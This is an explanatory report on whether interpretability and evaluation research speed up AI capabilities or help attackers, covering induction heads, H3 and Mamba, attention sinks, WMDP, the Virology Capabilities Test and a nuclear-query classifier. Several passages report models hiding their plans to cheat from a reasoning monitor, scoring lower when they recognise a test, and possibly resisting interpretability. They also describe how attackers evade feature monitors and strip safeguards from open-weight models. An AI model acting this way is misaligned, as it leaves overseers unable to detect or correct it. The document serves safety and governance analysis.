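An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, gives the example of a model that has processed "the cat sat on the mat" and then reaches "the cat" again. Another head, in an earlier layer, has attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". When "cat" reappears, the induction head uses that record to find "sat" and copies it, which makes "sat" more likely to come next.

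The same rule works on a made-up name or a string of random letters. The Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads therefore account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. Later evidence supports this, at least for simple tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off the induction heads in three small models that had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

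### Hungry Hungry Hippos and Hyena

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size. At each step the new memory is x<sub>i</sub> = Ax<sub>i−1</sub> + Bu<sub>i</sub>, where u<sub>i</sub> is the current input and training sets the matrices A and B. By 2022 these models did well on audio but were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

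Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why state space models were worse than transformers at language modeling. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and had to answer "2". Transformers scored 100% on both. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the marker task, and 86% and 78% on associative recall.

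Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens far apart. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM<sub>diag</sub>(SSM<sub>shift</sub>(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three transformations of the input, ⊙ multiplies them number by number, and each SSM is a state space model. If the text contains "a 2", the shift memory still holds "a" when the layer processes "2". Multiplying the two lets the layer store "2" in its long-term memory as the value that goes with "a". When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves "2". The layer does roughly what a pair of attention heads does in a Transformer, with less computation on long texts.

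H3 scored almost 100% on both tasks. On ordinary web text it had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older state space models and 20.6 for a Transformer. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer.

Most of that last gain did not depend on H3. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to one of the older designs, it scored 19.8. So mixing the two kinds of layer could provide 0.8 of the hybrid's one-point lead over the Transformer, and H3 added only 0.2. Their largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 5.4 on a standard text collection, against 5.7 for a Transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer, mainly because it updated a fixed-size memory.

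In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) built on H3 but removed attention altogether. They chose their design using a larger set of artificial tasks, described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They report that Hyena matched a Transformer with 20% less training computation, but their figures for models with 355 million parameters show a saving of about 18% and a slightly worse perplexity, 9.2 against 9.1. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Hyena ran 100 times as fast as attention.

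Models ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on real text, which was perhaps the most useful result for a developer. If this held for large models, a laboratory could test dozens of designs on artificial tasks and fully train only the best. An interpretability finding can therefore speed up research even if no product uses the architecture it inspired.

A 20% saving is less significant than it sounds because AI researchers regularly find ways to use less computation. If ordinary progress halves the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a one-off saving of 20% equals about 2.6 months of progress (8 × log₂ 1.25). This estimate assumes that the saving holds for large models, which Poli and colleagues did not test, and that nobody would have found it otherwise.

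### From H3 to Nemotron

Neither H3 nor Hyena became a standard architecture, but one of their descendants, Mamba, is in wide use. Gu and Dao (2023) pointed out that earlier state space models apply the same update to every token, so they have trouble choosing which tokens to remember. In Mamba, the update depends on the token, a change Gu and Dao motivated with the induction-head task. They based their layer partly on H3 and report that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched Transformers twice its size.

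The chipmaker NVIDIA then adopted a later version. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which use only part of the network for each token), with a few attention layers. The 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has the same kind of design, as do the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

This is more than people expected. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, called this type of architecture unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter added that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. Nemotron is a counterexample to the commenter's claim if Mamba counts as such an advance. The post's prediction may still be right, since NVIDIA's models are not the most capable and the companies that make the most capable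 ones seldom publish their architectures.

Other hybrids draw less on H3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three fixed-memory layers for each full-attention layer. Its developers trained models with two fixed-memory mechanisms and compared them, and the one they chose scored about five points higher on a test of general knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the one they rejected, Gated DeltaNet. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), part of Gated DeltaNet comes from a 2021 method that predates the Anthropic paper.

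Like H3, these designs do often include a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) traces this component through several earlier designs. It can do the job of the first head in an induction pair. However, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* removed the convolution from its version of Gated DeltaNet, and its conclusions about long texts did not change.

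Mamba probably would not have appeared much later without research on induction heads. Fu and colleagues attribute associative recall to a 2016 paper, and they took H3's multiplications from linear attention, an existing method. Researchers already knew that state space models were bad at language and wanted to fix them. The Anthropic paper gave them a good reason to think that recall was the ability to improve, which may have saved them some months of trying other things.

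### Attention sinks

A more widely used change to Transformers came from the observation that many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, even when it carries almost no information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of this behaviour. In some common models, the first token gets more attention than any other in 98% of heads.

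A widely discussed explanation is arithmetical. A head turns its relevance scores s into weights with the softmax function:

weight on token i = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>

The attention weights always add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place, and researchers call it an attention sink.

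One remedy is to add a term to the denominator that belongs to no token. Suppose a head sees two tokens and gives both a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 1/2. Adding e³, or about 20, to the denominator reduces each weight to about 0.045, so the head passes on less than a tenth of what it did before. OpenAI used this remedy in two open-weight models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned term for each head, "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", which lets the head attend to no tokens.

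OpenAI gives no figure for how much this helped. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller to add 1 to the denominator, and reports that the version in gpt-oss makes training more stable. That version may not have removed the underlying behaviour. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss probably still relies on unusually large activations at the first token, because the new term can absorb attention but can't supply any information.

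The evidence for Alibaba's solution is much better. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of a gate, which multiplies parts of a layer's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The gate worked best directly after attention. In a 15-billion-parameter model, placing it there cut perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 58.8% to 60.8%. A simpler version, with one gate per head, added only 1.6 million parameters and worked nearly as well. It beat a model with 400 million parameters added in the ordinary way.

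The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, one ungated model failed to train, while the gated version did better than it had at a lower rate. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba later used gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

It is doubtful that either change came from interpretability. Qiu and colleagues set out to learn what gates contribute. They tried many variants and kept what worked, as architecture researchers usually do, and found the effect on attention sinks when they analysed their best models. Miller's proposal came early. According to Su and colleagues, researchers first exploited attention sinks in 2023, began to study their mechanism in 2024 and turned to removing them in 2025. Some of the detailed explanation came later still. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in one small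 model to a circuit and showed that deleting a single term, the query bias, greatly weakened the sink.

Whether attention sinks count as an example of interpretability making AI more capable depends on the definition of interpretability. They count under a broad definition, because someone had to look inside a model to see where its attention went. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition for mechanistic work, which requires evidence of cause and effect. Most of the understanding that meets this definition came after the idea for the fix.

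The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), a paper on making chatbots handle very long conversations efficiently. The researchers trained two small models, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. Both learned about equally well, but the model with the sink token needed only that token to stay stable on long streams, while the other needed several. Because the work was meant to improve efficiency, a rule asking safety researchers to withhold their findings would not have applied to it.

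### Training on a model's own features

Some recent work connects interpretability to capability much more directly, by using what researchers find inside a model to train it. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, tried to make a model invent fewer facts. They trained probes to read a model's activations and flag claims that were probably false. They then used the probes' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which taught the model to correct itself when it was unsure.

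The whole procedure made Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, 58% less likely to invent facts, while its scores on standard tests stayed about the same. This made the model more reliable, and the method could be used for other goals that are hard to score, since running a probe costs much less than paying a person to check each claim.

Internal features can shape training without serving as a reward. In concept ablation fine-tuning, a method published in 2025, researchers looked for directions in a model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts and blocked them during further training. They tested it on models that become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Blocking the right directions made malicious answers about ten times rarer, and the models still learned the coding task.

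The main objection, which also applies to deception detectors, is that training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. OpenAI saw something similar in 2025 with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the model for planning to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

A developer can reduce the danger by having a frozen copy of the original model read the new model's output, and running the probe on that copy. This prevents the new model from evading the probe by changing its own activations. The new model can still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy represents as true, so the developer also needs a check that isn't used in training, such as having people look up a sample of claims.

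Users benefit now when a model invents fewer facts. But if developers routinely train against their best detectors, they may lose the ability to catch a model that is deceiving them. Publishing the method could then do harm even if it made no model more capable.

### "Pretty much zero"

Not everyone accepts that interpretability has any real capability externality. In an online debate soon after the Hyena paper appeared, one safety researcher asked for a single substantial advance in the state of the art on which transparency research had a decisive influence. He thought its record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Another participant offered Hyena as the standard example. The later cases allow a better answer:

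| Case | Did the designers credit interpretability? | Did anyone measure the gain? | Who adopted it? | Was it hard to find otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Yes | Yes, in small models | NVIDIA, through Mamba | Probably not |
| Extra softmax term | Partly | OpenAI gave no separate figure | OpenAI, in gpt-oss | No, Miller had proposed it in 2023 |
| Gated attention | Not as its starting point | Yes | Alibaba | No, a systematic search found it |
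| Features as rewards | Yes | Yes, for invented facts | No leading developer, as far as is public | Possibly |

No case clearly passes all four tests, so the sceptic's challenge, read strictly, has not been met. The claim that the effect on capabilities is "pretty much zero" is harder to defend, because H3 had some influence on models that companies now use, and Goodfire's method depends on interpretability in a way that the others don't.

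The lack of a major case so far is also weak evidence that the future risk is low. A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* noted that few claimed advances of any kind last, so each one provides little information, while a single success could have a very large effect. If each advance inspired by interpretability had a 5% chance of mattering a great deal, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the first 20 did.

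### Measuring the overlap

The same sceptic suggested that, instead of relying on such arguments, researchers could measure a model's general capability and safety before and after applying a technique. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) uses a related approach to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability.

The researchers began with many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This sum captured about three quarters of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

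Scores on some safety tests closely followed how capable the model was. These tests included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could raise its scores on these tests simply by building a more capable model, then present the result as progress on safety. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks followed capability much less closely. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to look less safe.

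Whether a safety score improves with capability can depend as much on the measure as on the topic. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score improved with capability because it also rewards correct answers, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy barely improved.

Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis on newer models and again found one dominant factor. It also found a smaller second factor, which separated models good at long tasks with tools from models better at mathematics and images. A single score still describes general capability fairly well, but a technique could improve one kind of capability without changing the score much.

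This approach suits techniques that change a model. Goodfire's result looks good by its standard, because invented facts became rarer while scores on standard tests stayed about the same. But correlations across models don't show what a particular technique does, since a developer may improve safety and capability in the same release for unrelated reasons. Comparing a model before and after the technique is applied is a better way to measure its effect.

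Neither method would have detected interpretability's contribution to H3, a new architecture that other people designed using Anthropic's finding about induction heads. The Anthropic researchers did not improve any model themselves, so they would have measured no capability gain.

### What interpretability now does for safety

Even a small increase in capabilities could be a net harm if interpretability did nothing for safety. Barez and colleagues organise their 2026 survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. The main uses they describe are editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour and monitoring its internal state. Monitoring has probably advanced the most. In one experiment, researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a hidden trigger was active.

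Barez and colleagues think behavioural safety measures such as RLHF and red-teaming fail against sophisticated problems like a model that only pretends to be aligned, but they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle these problems. They also warn that a partial or mistaken understanding could make people too confident. Their list of open problems includes whether the methods work on architectures other than the Transformer. If hybrids such as Nemotron spread, models could become harder to interpret because of an architecture that interpretability helped to inspire.

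The benefits and the side effects have both been modest so far. In the discussion of H3, one critic complained that more papers had used interpretability to improve capability than to improve alignment. He knew of only one new alignment method that had come from it, a form of steering vector. Others added work on editing what a model knows and a method for making models more truthful, reportedly inspired by research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. One participant also argued that anyone who doubts interpretability can do much for safety should doubt it can do much for capability. That seems right for findings that only explain how models work. It is less convincing for tools built for one purpose, since a probe that detects invented facts has a clear use even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

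Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that the company would try to use interpretability to gain a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. A bank that must tell people why it refused them a loan might pay more for a model that can be inspected, even if it is no better at judging loans. Amodei was partly trying to persuade competitors to invest in interpretability too, so he had a reason to emphasise the advantage. But if he is right, companies will increasingly want to keep their best interpretability tools private, whether or not publishing them would be dangerous.

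## Whether interpretability and evaluation research help attackers

Safety research can help an attacker without making any model more capable. A paper on how a chatbot's safeguards work, or how developers test them, might show someone how to get past them and obtain help with a weapon. The same paper may help developers find and repair weaknesses, so what matters is whether attackers or developers gain more from it.

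### When publication favours the defender

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by the Oxford governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, proposes a way to judge whether publishing research helps attackers. The danger from a paper depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from each other. It also depends on whether they can use it, since one paper may contain everything an attacker needs while another is useless without a large investment and other expertise. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, as when a detector's design shows people how to avoid it.

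The benefit of publication to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem and how many people will look for a solution once they hear of it. An effective solution also has to exist and reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

The attackers who gain most from a published result are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies with what a researcher releases. A new insight mostly helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Working code helps less skilled people, because experts could write it from the paper. A model's weights help people who cannot afford to train one.

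Researchers sometimes say that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore this and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, since otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse to publish. But if only one laboratory follows this norm, another may still publish the result.

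Many arguments for openness in AI come from computer security, where most of these conditions favour disclosure. A vendor that learns of a flaw can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and may reach users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.

In other fields, publishing helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. There was no simple, complete fix short of replacing the systems one building at a time. Nuclear engineering is an even worse case, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

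Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to patch because it exploits ordinary social habits. They mentioned criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

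This is a good reason not to copy the customs of computer security, but it does not settle the matter for safety research, because Shevlane and Dafoe were writing in 2020, largely about systems that generate text and speech. A weakness in a model's own safeguards is closer to a software flaw, and the developer can sometimes fix it for everyone, depending on who holds the model's weights.

### Attackers with and without the weights

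When a company keeps its model's weights private and sells access over the internet, customers see what the model writes but cannot read or change its activations. A paper on the model's internals might still suggest what sort of request would get past a safeguard, but an attacker would have to try such requests on the company's servers, where the company can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. The company can also repair the model for all its customers at once.

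Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can study and alter the model in private. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old copies. People have weakened the safeguards of models with public weights by using knowledge of how a model represents refusal.

Keeping such knowledge secret would not have made those models safe, because attackers who hold the weights have other methods. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that even if a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, users may put the knowledge back with further training. Suppose 10 people want to remove a model's safeguards and 8 of them could do it by retraining. Withholding the interpretability research then stops at most 2, while withholding the weights could stop all 10. The research matters more if it makes removing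 safeguards cheap or easy enough for people who would never have tried retraining to succeed.

Barez and colleagues describe several other ways to misuse interpretability. If a developer monitors a model by watching certain features, an attacker who knows which ones can look for inputs that don't activate them. Methods for correcting a model's factual errors can also insert falsehoods, and steering vectors can push a model towards harmful behaviour as well as away from it. Barez and colleagues class this kind of risk as current rather than future.

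They still reject restrictions on interpretability research. They argue that a better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets independent researchers repeat the work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They conclude that, because these methods are dual-use, developers should deploy and evaluate them with care.

Their advice to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour is compatible with this if it covers only findings about particular systems. A paper on how to find the features behind refusal is useful to every developer, but a list of the features that one company's monitor currently tracks mostly helps people who want to evade that monitor. The company can share that list privately with its auditors.

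The historical argument is weaker than the argument from scrutiny. Even if attackers and defenders both gained from earlier discoveries, defenders may not have gained more, which is the comparison Shevlane and Dafoe care about. That comparison probably favours defenders when a company runs its own model and can act on what outsiders find, but less so when thousands of people already have copies that nobody can repair.

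Barez and colleagues also suggest precautions that make secrecy less necessary. They recommend that developers combine several safeguards that work in different ways, so that knowing about one doesn't defeat the others. Developers could also have people who fully understand the safeguards try to defeat them before deployment. Publishing the design adds little risk if the safeguards survive this test, and a failure shows the developer that they depended on secrecy. This advice is less useful for models with public weights, because whoever runs the model can leave out any monitor that isn't part of it.

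Interpretability also gives defenders methods that might not exist otherwise. Li and colleagues adapted earlier work on steering to make models forget hazardous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They compared a model's activations when told that it was a novice in a dangerous subject with its activations when told that it was an expert. They then retrained the model to minimise

L = L<sub>forget</sub> + αL<sub>retain</sub>

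L<sub>forget</sub> is small when the model's activations on hazardous text have moved from the expert's towards the novice's. L<sub>retain</sub> grows if the model's activations on ordinary text change, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving the model's other knowledge.

The researchers tried this on Yi-34B, a model with public weights. Its accuracy on their biosecurity questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Probes trained on the modified model's activations did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the knowledge was not merely hidden. An automated attack that got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the modified model after 2,500.

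That attack used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so it is weak evidence that the method is robust. The method also removed too much: in tests on a smaller model, it reduced knowledge of introductory virology and computer security as well as the dangerous material. But it gives a company that serves such a model a defence that a jailbreak cannot easily undo, because the dangerous knowledge is no longer in the model. Li and colleagues built this defence on published interpretability research, which secrecy might have kept from them.

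### Questions, elicitation and scores

An evaluation can help an attacker in three ways, and each calls for a different precaution. The most obvious is that the test itself can contain dangerous information. A thorough test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon would include questions about making one, with an answer key, so someone who stole the test would have part of the instructions for making the weapon.

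An article in Lawfare argues that weapons evaluations risk breaking American export-control law even when American companies run them in good faith and entirely within the United States. It argues that the government should clarify the rules so that companies can comply without giving up useful tests.

Elicitation techniques are harder to keep secret because those that improve a model's answers during a test can also improve a product. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Companies will look for such general techniques whether or not safety testers publish theirs, so testers would achieve little by withholding them.

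The case for secrecy is stronger when a technique is specific to a dangerous task. Suppose testers assemble worked examples and software tools that make a model much better at planning how to produce a nerve agent. Few honest customers need this material, so a company is unlikely to develop it for commercial reasons. Other testers do need it, because without it a government institute might get poor answers from a model and declare the model safe, even though a determined user could get much better ones. The testers could share the material with vetted colleagues and publish only a general account of what they did.

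An evaluation's scores can be sensitive even if every question is harmless. A weapons programme could train several versions of a model, test each one and keep the highest-scoring one. The sensitivity of scores is one reason why Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations a harder area for cooperation than verification.

A published test of weapons knowledge is probably most useful to a fairly small group, programmes with enough engineers to train a model but too few weapons experts to judge it. A state's weapons programme can ask its own scientists to write a test. A handful of criminals may have nobody who could write one, but they are unlikely to train a model either. Criminals who only use existing models might learn more from a public ranking, which would show them which model to ask.

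A weapons programme also learns little from a knowledge test about how close it is to a weapon. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. A test that followed a whole project from planning to production would be far more informative for a regulator and, for the same reason, far more useful to the programme, so the most realistic tests need the most protection.

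### Separating the method from the dangerous content

Several projects have tried to publish testing or monitoring methods without publishing anything that would help someone build a weapon, but they differ in what they withhold.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) replaces dangerous questions with safer ones on related subjects. These cover knowledge that is needed before a dangerous step, closely related to it or a component of it. The version that Li and colleagues describe has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They released it because most tests of hazardous knowledge were private, which made it hard for outside researchers to develop and compare methods such as unlearning.

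The team removed every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check that publication complied with export controls. The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The public questions could therefore stand in for the more dangerous private ones, at least for those models and that unlearning method.

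This result also shows the limit of withholding questions. If public questions measure hazardous knowledge nearly as well as secret ones, anyone can use them to measure it, including a weapons programme. Li and colleagues withheld the dangerous facts but left people able to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has, which seems reasonable for a test of background knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical work. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. The test's questions describe laboratory experiments that have gone wrong and ask what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio left out a small amount of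 material it judged too hazardous, and access to the questions is restricted.

Restricting the VCT's questions makes more sense than restricting WMDP's, because people who want the answers are less likely to have them already. Much of the biology in WMDP is available through ordinary online sources, while the VCT covers tacit knowledge, which virologists normally pick up from colleagues. SecureBio discarded questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so publishing the answer key would put answers online that non-experts could not find there before.

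The harm from doing so would still be limited. Laboratories use the techniques in the test every day for beneficial research, and o3 was already giving the public advice on them. A model that can answer new questions about a failed experiment is more useful to a malicious beginner than a few hundred fixed answers. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) therefore focuses on restricting the models. It proposes that companies block detailed help with dangerous pathogens by default and lift the block for vetted researchers.

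Developers can still report results on a restricted test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one model's score on the VCT's text-only questions and compares it with an expert score of 21.1%. It lists 279 questions in the full test, down from the original 322. SecureBio had noticed early on that models' answers consistently differed from the answer key on a few questions. A drawback of restricting access is that readers who cannot see a disputed question cannot judge whether the model's answer or the key is right.

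The UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect software avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on hazardous content. It is an openly available framework for running evaluations, and testers can supply their own questions. An international network of AI safety institutes used Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, in a joint testing pilot. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on such frameworks would probably not reveal sensitive information or give a rival the elicitation methods and scores that make other evaluations risky. A framework that came with ready-made prompts or tools would include some elicitation methods, but mostly general ones that companies develop anyway.

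Evaluations of nuclear weapons risk are harder to conduct openly, because a private company may not be allowed to know enough to write the test. Anthropic said in an announcement quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that the sensitivity of the information makes it hard for a company to evaluate the risk alone. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a top secret environment.

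After a year of tests, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern the development of nuclear weapons. The list described what to look for but not how to build a bomb. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations with Claude. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, to protect the privacy of real users, and the NNSA checked whether it had classified them correctly.

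The classifier was right about 96% of the time. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. If these figures all come from one set of 300 prompts, about 230 of the prompts were dangerous and 70 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless conversations would have about a 6% chance (0.96⁷⁰) of making no mistakes on 70 of them. Students and engineers have many harmless conversations about nuclear physics, so even a low rate of false alarms could affect many people. Anthropic has since deployed the classifier and says in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that early data from real conversations suggest it works well.

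Anthropic published its general approach and these results but not the list of signs. It also promised to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An attacker could use a working copy of the classifier to check which wordings escape detection, which is a good reason not to give the public one. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. After its creators removed the articles that their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

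A rival state could probably build such a classifier from the published approach alone. China's and Russia's nuclear weapons experts could write their own lists of warning signs. Everyone would be safer if Chinese and Russian chatbots also refused to help would-be bomb makers, and the United States would not have to reveal any nuclear secrets for that to happen. A rival without a nuclear programme would find the list harder to write, but a rival like that is also the most dangerous one to give the list to.

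| Project | What its makers published | What they withheld | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions, the unlearning method and code | 122 biology questions | They contained sensitive information |
| VCT | How they wrote the test, and scores | Open access to the questions | Practical know-how that is hard to find, and the risk that models would memorise it |
| Inspect | Software for running tests | Nothing that the software needs | Testers can keep their own questions private |
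| Nuclear classifier | The general approach and test results | The list of warning signs | It could help people evade detection or reveal nuclear information |

### Tests that a model recognises

Developers may have reason to hide a test even if its questions would be useless to an attacker. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. If a model has memorised a share m of the questions and can answer a share a of the rest, its score is

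m + (1 − m)a

A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of such questions, and can work out 40% of the rest, will score 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.4), or 58%. If the developer has decided to add safeguards at a score of 50%, it will add them to a model that may not need them.

Models can also score lower when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have done this more often since January 2025. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of four-choice questions correctly, but recognises half of them as test questions and does no better than guessing on those. It will score (0.5 × 25%) + (0.5 × 60%), or 42.5%, which is below the developer's threshold of 50%. This mistake is worse than a false alarm because the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards.

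Keeping test questions secret prevents models from memorising them. It only partly prevents models from recognising a test, since a model may recognise one from its format or artificial setting even when the questions are new. Testers who want to know how a model acts when it doesn't detect a test therefore also need tasks that resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that published tests caused the change in models' behaviour.

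Testers can publish a random half of their questions and keep the other half secret to check for memorisation. A model that does much better on the published half was probably trained on it. WMDP's 122 private questions are less suitable for this check because the team chose them for being sensitive, so a difference in scores might only reflect a difference in difficulty.

The secret questions may eventually leak and need replacing. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 a question. Harder questions are likely to cost more. For the VCT, 68 experts contributed over 500 questions, and only 322 remained after review, editing and attempts by non-experts to answer them.

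All this supports keeping the questions secret, but not the method for writing them. SecureBio has explained how it recruited virologists, had other experts review their questions and removed those that a web search could answer. A model given this explanation would still have to identify what went wrong in the experiment. Other institutes, including those in rival states, could use the method to write their own questions, and critics could point out flaws in the method.

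A published method might still help a model work out when someone is testing it. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may also learn to arrange their internal computations to resist interpretability methods once people deploy those methods or describe them online, a possibility they compare to models' awareness of evaluations. If deploying a method is enough to cause the problem, keeping the paper secret won't prevent it. A developer could instead exclude descriptions of its tests from its own training data, which would leave other researchers free to read them.

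## Whether rivals adopt the safety techniques they are given

Sharing a safety technique with a rival prevents accidents only if the rival uses it. People most often cite nuclear weapons as the precedent, because the United States has helped Moscow guard its weapons against unauthorised use but refused similar help to China and Pakistan.

### Locks on other countries' bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer can't do much with the weapon. The first ones, which the United States fitted to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones are built deep inside the weapon and disable it after several wrong guesses.

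Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024):

| Country | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Simple locks | Described how they worked |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex locks | Withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Withheld them |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security technology | Shared it |

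In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department official John McNaughton discussed the locks in a public speech. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States could share the basic designs because both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

Ding argues that complex locks are much harder to share than simple ones. An engineer can understand a combination lock from a description, but a modern lock is part of the weapon's design. Anyone who helps to install one learns a lot about that weapon and may reveal a lot about their own. The helpers also have to pass on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries must work together for years. Their governments will allow this only if they trust each other enough.

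American and Russian weapons scientists built trust with each other after the Soviet Union collapsed. They agreed on security rules before they met, and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques rather than particular warheads.

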